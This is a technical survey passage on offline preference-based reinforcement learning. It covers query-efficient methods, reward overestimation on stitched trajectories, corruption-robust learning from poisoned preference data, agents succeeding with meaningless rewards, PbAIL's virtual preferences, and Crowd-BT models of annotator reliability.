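| Task | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a toy problem with 3-step episodes | 30 | 4 | 4 |
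| Gridworld, 4 × 4 squares | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot, with data from a random policy | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treatment of simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The saving over OPRL is between 23% and 30% in the three middle tasks, 65% for sepsis and 87% in the toy problem. The toy problem's saving is so high largely because of its design. Every stored trajectory passes through the same part of the environment, so comparing them provides little information about a penalty that a simulated detour reveals immediately.

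For sepsis, Sim-OPRL still needed three times as many comparisons as the online method, which keeps learning the dynamics as it runs. Further tests on the toy problem show that Sim-OPRL depends heavily on its dynamics model. With few recordings, the number of comparisons needed rose sharply. Removing the penalty for uncertain dynamics from either the simulated trajectories or the final policy lowered performance. Data from a good but imperfect policy worked best. Recordings of a perfect policy all showed the same sequence of actions, which left almost nothing to compare, and very poor policies rarely reached the states that mattered.

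Pace and colleagues point out that hospitals might prefer to show experts synthetic patients instead of real records. But the experiments did not involve human judges, and although a scripted teacher can score any simulated patient, a doctor may not know how to judge one whose vital signs change in impossible ways. The theory gives no usable values for the penalty weights, which the researchers set by hand.

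### Overrated routes

A reward model can overrate a route that nobody compared, even when the labels are correct. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Tu, Sun and colleagues, gives a small example. An agent can go from its starting state to state 5 through either state 3 or state 4. The dataset contains the whole route through state 3, but only separate halves of the route through state 4.

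| Route | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Through state 3, recorded in full | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Through state 4, stitched from two recordings | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The predicted rewards agree with every preference in the example, but the model overrates both halves of the stitched route, and no comparison covers their combination. Ordinary offline algorithms search for such combinations, so the agent takes the worse route. Penalties for unfamiliar actions don't help much, because every individual step is in the data.

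Tu and colleagues respond by first training their policy to imitate complete recorded trajectories with high predicted returns. As training proceeds, they put more weight on the estimated value of each action, which lets the policy depart from those trajectories. They also train several reward models and put their outputs on a common scale before averaging them.

With crowdsourced human labels, the method averaged 82.9 on nine datasets of walking and running robots. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 77.4, and a standard offline algorithm with learned rewards scored 73.3. Those two scores come from other papers, so the set-ups may differ in small ways. Keeping the weight constant lowered the new method's average to 79.6. Rescaling the rewards helped when they were learned but hurt when the true reward was used, which supports the researchers' view that rescaling compensates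 for errors in the reward model.

### When trajectories and labels are partly corrupted

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers the worst case, in which an attacker inspects the whole dataset and changes the labels, the trajectories or both in a fraction ε of it, in any way. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers all milder errors that affect the same fraction of the data.

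Their method first screens out comparisons with abnormal trajectory features. It then fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons.
2. Keep the fraction 1 − ε to which the model gives the highest probability, and set the others aside.
3. Refit to those, choose again from the full set, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

The labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which have the most influence under ordinary cross-entropy, then have none. The final step is pessimistic planning with an offline algorithm that also tolerates corrupted trajectories.

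How much performance the corruption can cost depends on coverage:

| What the data must cover | Growth of the bound with ε | Effect of cutting ε tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the space of features | Almost proportional to ε | Approaches 10 times smaller as ε shrinks |
| The directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4), for small ε | 1.8 times smaller |
| Those directions, and the target policy's average features | √ε | 3.2 times smaller |

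Collecting more data does not remove this loss, because the attacker corrupts the same fraction of a larger dataset. Cleaning the data or recording more varied behaviour can reduce the loss.

The bounds show how the loss scales but are far too loose to predict its size. For 30-step episodes, 10 features and 1% corruption, the √ε bound is about 2,800 with all its constants set to 1, while no policy in such a task can earn more than 95. The theory also requires the reward and the dynamics to be linear in known features, and the user has to supply ε. An audit can estimate the share of wrong labels but may miss altered trajectories. The experiments so far are preliminary simulations in a gridworld.

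*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several agents, each with its own preferences. The goal becomes an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If the data cover everything, the loss is again almost proportional to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent might depart from it, the loss grows with √ε. The algorithms for these two cases take too long to run in practice. A third algorithm keeps the √ε rate and runs much faster because it computes a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions.

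### Good results from meaningless rewards

Offline learning often works even when the reward is badly wrong, despite what these guarantees might suggest. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on meaningless rewards clearly beat both the recorded behaviour and behaviour cloning, and a few even beat agents trained on the true reward.

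In preference learning, a model would learn the negated reward if every label were reversed, and the zero reward if every label were a tie. An agent can therefore succeed on some datasets even when the preferences are useless or completely backwards.

Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so bad recordings are shorter than good ones. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything beyond the recorded data, including whatever would follow a fall. The robot can stay within the data for a whole episode only by staying upright, and the recordings in which it stays upright are mostly ones in which it hops well. The researchers call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Behaviour cloning lacks it because it copies one action at a time without accounting for whether the next states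 will lead to a fall.

Formally, the agent maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the behaviour the data cover. If every policy that meets this condition is good, the reward hardly matters. It also hardly matters when the data are recordings of an expert, because the agent can then meet the condition only by acting like the expert.

The effect largely disappeared on the HalfCheetah recordings, where agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. These recordings all last 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. The effect was weaker on Hopper recordings that mixed many policies of different skill, where an agent can survive in good and bad ways. Of the algorithms tested, the two with provable pessimism coped best with wrong rewards, while conservative Q-learning, a popular method, failed almost completely with them on the two-legged Walker2d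 robot.

This complicates the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Broad coverage raises the best performance an agent can reach with a good reward, but it removes the protection that narrow data can give against a bad one. A team with unreliable annotators may therefore do better with a narrow set of competent recordings. But if the recordings favour the wrong behaviour, even a correct reward may fail to produce the right behaviour.

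### Testing whether the preferences mattered

Shin and colleagues noticed the same problem when choosing datasets for OPRL. They trained agents on 17 standard datasets with the true reward, with zeros, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. On 12 of them, the loss in performance from using an uninformative reward was below their threshold of 20%. On five, including the recordings of expert HalfCheetah and Hopper policies, results were more than 5% better with the average reward than with the true one. With zero rewards, their main algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning, so it can do well from good recordings alone. The reward mattered mainly where the data were random or came from many different tasks.

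Two OPRL results show that a high score can be misleading. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and training with the true reward scores 100, OPRL scored 103 on a medium-quality HalfCheetah dataset. A constant reward scored 97 on the same data, so very little of OPRL's score can be attributed to the preferences. On the larger of two mazes, OPRL scored 86, but constant rewards did worse than a random policy, so this lower score is much better evidence that the agent learned from the preferences.

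Anyone reporting results from offline preferences should therefore train some control agents on the same data, with the same algorithm and settings:

1. Set every reward to zero.
2. Draw every reward at random.
3. Shuffle the preference labels among the pairs and refit the reward model, which keeps everything about the pipeline except the information in the labels.
4. Clone the recorded behaviour.
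5. If a ground-truth reward exists, train on it as well.

Each needs several runs, because the differences can be smaller than the variation between runs. The results also depend on how the code handles the end of an episode. Li and colleagues removed the markers for falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data when they trained on wrong rewards. With the markers in place, a negated reward can favor falling, because a fall ends the penalties.

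The share of the possible improvement that the preferences account for is

(score with preferences − best control score) / (score with true reward − best control score),

where the control scores come from the first four agents. If the denominator is close to zero, the dataset cannot show whether the preferences are any good, and the experimenter needs a different one. Li and colleagues propose a related measure for the dataset itself: the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst result under zero, random and negated rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the measure is 5. If the worst is 20, it is 1.25, and the agent depends heavily on the reward.

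Such controls could explain why Yang and colleagues' Adroit agents did so well with labels that mostly contradicted the reward. Their performance would be due to the recordings if a zero-reward agent matched it, and to the labels if that agent fell far short.

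## Generating virtual preferences from offline data

A reward model can fit every offline preference and still give inaccurate rewards for an agent's early behaviour, which rarely resembles the behaviour recorded in the offline data. Virtual preferences address this by comparing the two.

### Why the reward model misjudges a beginner

In the Pusher task of Zhang and colleagues, the recorded arms push a cylinder, while an untrained arm swings far away from it. If annotators preferred clips with a faster arm because a fast push brings the cylinder to its target sooner, a reward model could fit all their answers by rewarding speed. That reward works when the arm is touching the cylinder, but it would also reward an untrained arm for flailing in empty air. The offline preferences would not correct this error because no recording shows an arm far from the cylinder.

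Rewards learned from other kinds of human input have the same weakness. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots in unfamiliar situations, warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states missing from its training data.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this directly. They took ten policies from early in training and ranked their trajectories once by predicted return and once by true return. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With a reward model fitted only to offline preferences, the rankings agreed poorly for Pusher and the Ant robot. Agents trained on those reward models scored below a random policy in both tasks.

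More offline preferences on the same recordings would not help much, and asking annotators to judge the new behaviour would mean returning to online labelling, with its costs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model training, finds that preference data closer to the policy's own behaviour can reduce the mismatch term in its error bound. Virtual preferences provide such data without further annotation, because one member of every pair comes from the agent.

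### From a ranking of policies to a loss on samples

Zhang and colleagues call their method preference-based adversarial imitation learning, or PbAIL. It starts from a strong assumption: the behaviour policy b, which produced the recordings, is better than every other policy. Write v(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π under the learned reward r. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to whole policies instead of segments gives

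Pr(b ≻ π) = σ(v(b) − v(π)).

This probability should be high for every π, including the strongest competitor. PbAIL therefore looks for the reward function with the best worst case:

max over r, min over π, of log σ(v(b) − v(π)).

For a fixed reward, the policy with the highest value gives the minimum, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for that policy. For a fixed policy, the maximum comes from a reward that favours the recordings over that policy as strongly as possible. If v(b) is 3 and v(π) is 1, the probability is 0.88. If policy updates then raise v(π) to 4, the probability drops to 0.27, and the next reward updates raise it again by favouring the recordings. The method's name includes "adversarial" because the two kinds of update push the probability in opposite directions.

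Estimating the two values from whole trajectories would make the updates very noisy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each value in terms of single state–action pairs. Let x stand for a pair (s, a). The occupancy measure of a policy adds up the discounted probability of meeting x at each time step:

ρ_π(x) = Σ γ^(t−1) · Pr(the policy meets x at step t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a policy visits x at the first step and a different pair y at every later step. Then ρ(x) = 1 and ρ(y) = 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. If the reward is 0 at x and 3 at y, the policy's value is 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, which is also its discounted return. In general, v(π) is the sum of ρ_π(x) r(x) over all pairs x.

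The occupancy measure is not a probability distribution, because it adds up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. The total is 2 in the example and 100 at γ = 0.99, the value Zhang and colleagues used. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives the normalised occupancy d_π(x), which *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) interprets as the probability density of the pairs an agent experiences. In these terms,

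v(b) − v(π) = E[r(x) − r(x′)] / (1 − γ),

where x is a random draw from d_b and x′ from d_π.

The last step uses Jensen's inequality. The curve of log σ bends downwards everywhere, so its value at an average is at least as high as the average of its values:

log Pr(b ≻ π) ≥ E[log σ((r(x) − r(x′)) / (1 − γ))].

Every term on the right now involves one stored sample and one sample of the agent's behaviour. Apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ), it is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the preference x ≻ x′. Zhang and colleagues drop the factor and minimise

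L_virtual = −E[log σ(r(x) − r(x′))].

Each pair (x, x′) in this loss is a virtual preference.

### What happened to the factor

Zhang and colleagues write the bound with unnormalised occupancies, which keeps it valid but makes it extremely loose, although they call it tight. They weight each pair by ρ_b(x) ρ_π(x′), and these weights sum to 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. If the reward is zero everywhere, the true log-probability is −0.69 and the bound is about −6,900.

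The versions differ in a small example where γ is 0.9, so 1/(1 − γ) is 10, and the reward gap r(x) − r(x′) is 0.3 for half the pairs and −0.1 for the rest.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True log-probability, log σ(10 × 0.1) | −0.31 |
| Jensen bound, with the factor inside the sigmoid | −0.68 |
| 10 × average of log σ(gap) | −6.5 |
| 100 × average of log σ(gap), the published form | −65 |

All three bounds are valid. The third row follows from the second because log σ(hz) is at least h log σ(z) when h ≥ 1. Minimising L_virtual therefore raises a lower bound on the log-probability, but this bound is much weaker than the one Jensen's inequality gives.

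Even the Jensen bound is exact only when the gap is identical for every pair, which requires all stored samples to share one reward and all the agent's samples to share another. If any sample appears in both sets, the two rewards must be equal, so the reward is constant everywhere. If the sets do not overlap, the bound can be exact while the stored samples score higher, but the reward then does not distinguish better actions from worse ones among the agent's own.

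A cleaner justification for the loss is to have the Bradley–Terry model compare policies by (1 − γ)v(π), a discounted average reward per step. Jensen's inequality then gives L_virtual directly, with no factor. This choice matters because the reward model must also fit the offline preferences, which fix the scale of its rewards. If it trained only on virtual preferences, it could absorb the factor by changing that scale, and the choice would hardly matter. A reward gap of 0.1 per step adds up to 6 over a 60-step segment, enough to predict an offline preference with 99.8% probability. Between two single samples, the same gap gives only 52%, so the virtual loss keeps pushing their rewards apart long after the offline loss has almost stopped changing.

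### One round of training

The combined loss is

L = L_pref + L_virtual,

where L_pref is the usual cross-entropy on the offline preferences. It teaches the model which recordings are better than others, while L_virtual compares the recordings with the agent's behaviour. In its basic form, PbAIL repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes an action, and the program adds the result to the replay buffer.
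2. The program draws one batch of samples from the offline data and another from the buffer.
3. The reward model takes one gradient step to lower L.
4. The policy takes one improvement step, using buffer samples scored by the updated reward model.

The fourth step uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The full method adds an initialisation phase and a network that estimates reliability.

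In the flailing arm example, suppose the reward model gives a stored push a reward of 0 and a fast swing through empty air 0.8. The virtual loss on this pair is 1.17. If we update the two rewards directly, one gradient step of size 0.5 moves them to 0.35 and 0.45, and a second moves them to 0.61 and 0.19. Flailing now earns less reward than pushing, so maximizing reward favours moving towards the cylinder. As the policy changes, its new behaviour enters the buffer and the reward model adjusts to that too.

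The sampling adds two approximations to the derivation. Drawing uniformly at random from the recordings gives late steps as much weight as early ones, whereas the occupancy measure discounts late steps. The replay buffer also mixes the behaviour of all earlier policies with that of the current one.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) tested a closely related method, which automatically ranks an expert above the agent, with either current or accumulated agent data. When the expert demonstrations for the Hopper robot switched from hopping forwards to hopping backwards partway through training, the version that used only current data adapted faster, because the version with the full history first had to unlearn its old comparisons. When the robot instead became 20% heavier, the full-history version did better. PbAIL resembles the full-history version,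 so its reward model should be steadier but slower to respond to a change in the agent.

### Single samples and whole segments

Offline preferences constrain only the sum of the rewards in a segment. A five-step segment with a total reward of 5 could earn 1 at every step, or 5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ambiguity does serious harm because most methods train a model on segment totals and then use its output for individual steps. *PAWS* uses segment totals both to train the model and to update the policy. It learns an advantage, a score for how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and adds it up over each stored segment. It then trains the policy to copy all the actions in a segment with a weight of exp(A/λ), where A is the segment's total advantage and λ controls how strongly the best segments dominate.

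With λ = 1, a segment with a total of 2 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a total of 0. Every action in a segment, good or bad, gets the same weight, so the method relies on a good action appearing in many good segments. In this offline form, the method never has to score the agent's own exploration, so it avoids the Pusher problem in a different way.

Virtual preferences constrain individual steps, but only according to where each step came from. If a stored segment contains four useful pushes and one pointless twitch, the rule ranks all five above the agent's samples. The twitch loses this advantage only if the agent makes the same movement often enough for it to appear on both sides of the comparisons. The reward model still depends on the offline preferences to learn that the twitch is pointless.

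### Likeness to adversarial imitation

PbAIL closely resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted from a technique for generating realistic images. GAIL trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell an expert's samples from the agent's. Writing D(x) for the predicted probability that x came from the agent, the discriminator maximises

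E[log D(x)] over the agent's samples + E[log(1 − D(x))] over the expert's samples.

The agent minimises log D(x), which moves it towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Updates to the agent and the discriminator alternate, as in PbAIL. Ho and Ermon prove that the discriminator's best score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when they match. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has the same policy as the expert.

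On the harder simulated robots, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a humanoid robot where behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward did.

GAIL classifies each sample separately, whereas PbAIL scores a stored sample against one of the agent's. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) uses the same paired loss, with real images as the stored samples and generated images as the agent's. Suppose a stored sample scores 5 and an agent's sample scores 1, where a higher score means more like the stored data. The separate loss pushes the stored score up with a strength of 0.007 and the agent's score down with a strength of 0.73. The paired loss pushes them in the same directions, each with a strength of 0.018. Jolicoeur-Martineau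 argues that training can stall when real data stop contributing to the updates, and found the paired versions more stable. Those experiments used images, so they are weak evidence about robots. A more certain advantage for PbAIL is that the paired loss has the same Bradley–Terry form as the offline loss, so the two are easy to add.

The paired loss still leads to imitation. *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2019) proves that the loss's best value also measures a distance between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. For PbAIL, this means that once the distribution of the agent's samples exactly matches that of the recordings, no reward model can bring the virtual loss below log 2 (about 0.69). Before that point, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that an unrestricted reward model ranks each sample by its frequency in the recordings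 divided by its frequency in the agent's behaviour. A movement that makes up 4% of the recordings and 1% of the agent's behaviour gets a higher reward than one that makes up 2% and 1%, whether or not either helps with the task.

Only the offline preferences can therefore train the agent to do better than the recordings, and GAIL doesn't use them. Sikchi and colleagues show that such comparisons can help a lot even with expert demonstrations. On two tasks, opening a door and turning a pen with a robot hand, their agents failed with only the automatic rankings but succeeded once the researchers added rankings of ten trajectories, labelled from the ground-truth reward. Their loss also differs usefully from PbAIL's because it trains the reward towards a fixed number k on the better behaviour and towards 0 on the worse, so the gap has a target size instead of growing for as long as training continues.

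### When the agent is better than its data

Suppose the reward model gives a stored sample 0.5 and an agent's sample −0.5, and the stored one really is better. The gap is 1 and the virtual loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. Now suppose the agent has found a faster way to push the cylinder, which deserves a reward of 1.0, and the model has scored it correctly. The gap becomes −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training lowers the loss by raising the stored sample's reward and cutting the agent's:

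| Agent's sample | Reward of stored sample | Reward of agent's sample | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than the recording | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Better than the recording | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Like other flipped labels, the false virtual preference pushes harder than the true one, here by a factor of 2.3.

Correct offline preferences may not be enough to stop virtual preferences from misleading the reward model. For example, a reward model might have a single adjustable number w and give behaviour of quality q the reward wq. Half the stored samples have quality 0 and half have quality 1, and the human offline preferences correctly favour the latter, which pushes w up. The virtual preferences favour stored samples over the agent's behaviour, so they also push w up while that behaviour has quality −1. Once the agent reaches quality 2, they push w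 down, and the combined loss is lowest at w ≈ −0.29, where the model gives worse behaviour a higher reward.

A neural network is more flexible and can rank the recordings correctly while lowering the reward only for the new behaviour, but this still removes the agent's incentive to improve.

The replay buffer only partly reduces the problem. If the agent starts to outperform the recordings after 800,000 of 1,000,000 steps, most of the buffer still holds its earlier, worse behaviour, so most virtual preferences remain correct. But the false ones all concern the agent's best behaviour, and they can be enough to reverse that behaviour's ranking.

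Taken literally, PbAIL's assumption requires that no policy beat the behaviour policy under the true reward. Recordings from several people or programs of different skill violate it, because copying only the best of them would beat the mixture. The assumption can also hold for policies but fail for samples. Suppose an expert's trajectory earns 0, 1 and 2 in its three steps, and the agent's earns 0, 0 and 1. The expert is clearly better, but always preferring the expert's step is right for five of the nine possible pairs of steps. Three pairs are ties, and the rule is wrong about the pair in which the expert's first step earns 0 and the agent's last step earns 1.

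In practice, training can make progress under the weaker condition that, for each kind of behaviour, the agent's samples are usually worse than the recordings they are compared with.

A successful agent will eventually violate even this condition. Offline preferences are useful only if some recordings are better than others, so the mixture of policies that produced them is unlikely to be the best policy available. An agent that learns what the annotators wanted should outperform that mixture, and as it improves beyond the recordings, more of the virtual preferences become false. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, so their full method estimates the reliability of each virtual preference instead of trusting them all.

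## Estimating how far each preference can be trusted

PbAIL decides which virtual preferences to trust using a model first built to rank documents from the judgements of crowd workers, some of whom were careless. The model gives each judgement a reliability α, the probability that the annotator reported it correctly, and estimates α along with the scores. The first version had one α per annotator, later versions have one per label, and PbAIL has one per virtual pair. Letting α vary more freely makes it harder to estimate from the data.

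### One reliability per annotator

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, called their model Crowd-BT. Suppose an annotator reports that A is better than B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. Either the true preference is for A and the annotator reported it, or it is for B and the annotator reversed it. Adding the two probabilities gives

P = α σ(Δ) + (1 − α) σ(−Δ).

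With α = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With α = 0.5, P is 0.5 whatever the scores are, as it would be for an annotator clicking at random. An annotator with α = 0 always reports the opposite of the truth, so the model can reverse the answers and learn as much as from perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% random answers, which is equivalent to fixing α at 0.95 for everyone.

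The effect of a label on the scores depends on the slope of log P with respect to Δ:

(2α − 1) σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) / P.

A positive slope widens the gap in favour of the item the annotator preferred, and a negative one does the reverse.

| Reliability α | Push when the scores contradict the label (Δ = −1) | Push when they agree (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.73 | +0.27 |
| 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.23 |
| 0.7 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
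| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.50 |

The factor 2α − 1 removes a label's influence at α = 0.5 and reverses it below that. An α below 1 also weakens labels that the scores strongly contradict, as Christiano and colleagues' allowance does, so even a correct label can do little to fix a badly wrong score.

Maximizing the log-likelihood also adjusts α. The slope with respect to α is (2σ(Δ) − 1)/P, which is positive when the scores agree with the label and negative when they don't. An annotator's estimated reliability therefore rises when their labels agree with the current scores, which themselves depend on every annotator's estimated reliability.

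Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, prefer a different formula, P = σ(βΔ), with β between −1 and 1. Zero means random answers, and −1 means reversed ones. A Crowd-BT annotator with α = 0.9 and an annotator with β = 0.78 both pick the better item about 68.5% of the time when the gap Δ is 1. When the gap is 5, the first is right 89% of the time and the second 98%. Crowd-BT therefore fits annotators who make mistakes at a constant rate, like B-Pref's mistake teacher, while σ(βΔ) fits those who are unsure only about close calls, like the stoc teacher. Shejole and colleagues also prove that their algorithm never lowers the likelihood and that it converges to a stationary point, though not necessarily to the best fit; Crowd-BT has no comparable guarantee.

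On real data, Crowd-BT's gain was small. Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two passages was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain model and 67.0% for the plain model fitted to the majority vote on each pair. Crowd-BT rated about half the annotators as practically perfect, so there was little bad work to discount.

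Crowd-BT can estimate annotators' reliability even when they answer different questions, because the shared scores connect their answers. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, it ranked 95.5% of pairs correctly when every label was about a different pair, 89.4% with ten labels on each of 400 pairs, and 81.0% with twenty labels on each of 200. The estimated reliabilities correlated with the true ones at about 0.95 or better in all three cases.

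Reliability estimates can also guide which annotator gets which question. On the reading task, random choice needed 7,250 labels to reach 98% of the best accuracy. A program that chose both the pair and the annotator needed 1,850 when it ignored what an answer would reveal about the annotator, and 1,400 when it gave that information extra weight.

### Two solutions that fit equally well

Reversing the sign of every score and replacing every α with 1 − α leaves P unchanged. With α = 0.9 and Δ = 1, P is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685. With α = 0.1 and Δ = −1, P is again 0.685. Careful annotators judging by one set of scores therefore give the same answers, with the same probabilities, as annotators who judge by the opposite scores and usually report the reverse of what they think. No number of labels can distinguish the two cases, and an agent trained on scores with the wrong sign would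 seek the worst behaviour available.

Starting with α near 1 selects one of the two solutions. If α is exactly 1 for everyone, the symmetry disappears, because the true scores give this label a probability of 0.73 and the mirrored scores give it 0.27. The first fit therefore follows the majority of the labels. Once α can change, annotators who agree with that fit keep a high reliability, and the reliability of the others falls. To reach the mirrored solution gradually, everyone's reliability would have to pass through α = 0.5, where every label has probability 0.5 and the fit is no better than guessing.

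This works only if most labels are right. Chen and colleagues tested it with 100 simulated annotators and 4,000 labels. They compared starting α at 1 with starting it at a value based on each annotator's accuracy on five questions with known answers. The figures are the shares of pairs ranked correctly.

| Annotators' average accuracy | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
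|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 67% | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 33% | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 17% | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

Crowd-BT got only 10.9% of pairs right, but reversing its ranking would get 89.1% right, so the order was nearly right but reversed. Crowd-BT amplifies whichever direction the plain model's ranking favors. When annotators averaged 50% accuracy, the plain model happened to do slightly better than chance, and Crowd-BT raised the score from 0.542 to 0.849. At 33% average accuracy, the plain model did worse than chance, and Crowd-BT lowered the score further. Five known answers per annotator were enough to correct the direction.

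Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, found the same threshold with a reward function instead of a fixed list of items. Their model uses a signed trust value, so the mirror-image solution reverses the signs of both the trust and the reward. They started every expert with equal trust and the reward at zero, and ran 200 simulations for each mix of experts. The learned reward had the correct sign in every run with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, but in no run with one reliable expert and three reversers. Across all 66 possible mixes of ten experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversers, and experts who answered at random had little effect.

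The starting reward mattered as much as the starting trust. When Hosseini and colleagues began with large random rewards, the success rate with three reliable experts and one reverser fell from 100% to 36%. Random rewards rank the segments before the model is trained on any labels, and experts who happen to agree with that ranking gain trust. Ordinary network initialisation is usually safe, because success stayed at 92% or higher when the typical starting gap was 0.5 or less.

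### One reliability per label

Crowd-BT's estimate for an annotator is poor when that person has answered only a few questions. Even if someone marked the answers, 20 labels would establish a 70% accuracy only to within about 20 percentage points either way. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, therefore replaced the annotator's fixed α with the output of a neural network, which gives a separate value for each label. They called the method Deep Crowd-BT. Its reliability network has three inputs:

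1. An embedding of the annotator, which is a short list of numbers that the network learns for each person.
2. The average embeddings of the other people who judged the same pair, grouped by whether they preferred the first segment, preferred the second or called a tie.
3. The reward model's own predicted probability for the pair.

The second input can make a label more credible when it agrees with those of good annotators. The third uses what the reward model has learned from the whole crowd, which helps when only a few people have judged a pair. It also makes the estimate partly circular, because the reward model's predictions affect the weight given to labels that contradict them.

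Training starts with an initialisation phase that assumes nearly every label is right. Writing y for the label (1, 0 or 0.5 for a tie) and p for the plain Bradley–Terry probability, the loss is the average over all labels of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] − [0.99 log α + 0.01 log(1 − α)].

The first bracket fits the reward model as if there were no errors. The second pushes α towards 0.99 for every label, and Zhang and Kashima block its gradient from reaching the reward model. A target of exactly 1 would push the network's output towards the flat part of its sigmoid, where α barely responds to new evidence. After this phase, training switches to the full formula and alternates between a few steps on the reward and a few on the reliabilities, holding the other fixed each time. The reward network tended to produce very large scores, so a penalty keeps them near zero.

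Zhang and Kashima ran the test on recordings from four Atari games. They cut 50,000 clips of 30 steps from each game and simulated 2,500 annotators, each with a fixed accuracy drawn from the Beta(7,3) distribution, which has a mean of 70%. About 9% of annotators drawn this way are right less than half the time. Annotators could prefer either clip or call a tie, and a mistaken annotator picked one of the two wrong answers at random. When one clip was truly better, half the mistakes were therefore ties, and only about 15% of labels favored the worse clip. Each annotator judged at most 20 pairs, and each pair had at most ten judges. Zhang and Kashima then trained agents on the rewards from each method, using the same offline algorithm and three repeats.

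On Seaquest and Enduro, Deep Crowd-BT produced better final agents than either the plain model or majority voting. On Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting finished close to Deep Crowd-BT but learned more slowly. The plain model also finished about level with it on BeamRider. Removing parts of the network gave contradictory results. On Seaquest, removing the other annotators' labels hardly affected performance, but removing the reward model's prediction as well hurt it badly. On Breakout, removing the other annotators' labels hurt performance, but removing both inputs, which leaves ordinary Crowd-BT, produced a slightly better agent than the full method did. Zhang and Kashima suggest that the simpler model overfitted less.

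The simulated annotators may also explain this. Each had one fixed accuracy for every pair, easy or hard, as Crowd-BT assumes. Deep Crowd-BT therefore couldn't gain from detecting that some questions are harder than others in this test, and any advantage had to come from sharing information between annotators with few labels.

Language-model researchers use the same mixture. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip probability 1 − α for each label from the two answers' lengths, rewards and predictability to the model. It uses only the average and absolute difference of each quantity, so swapping the answers does not change the estimate. The estimator can learn that long, similar answers cause mistakes, but it cannot discount a label because of which answer the annotator chose. Training again begins with a warm-up, in which the flip estimator learns first.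 *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) returns to estimating each annotator's reliability, which it infers together with the true preference from several people's conflicting judgements of the same comparison.

### One reliability per virtual pair

PbAIL applies the formula to virtual preferences. For a stored sample x and an agent's sample x′, with Δ = r(x) − r(x′), the probability of the virtual preference is

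P = α(x, x′) σ(Δ) + (1 − α(x, x′)) σ(−Δ),

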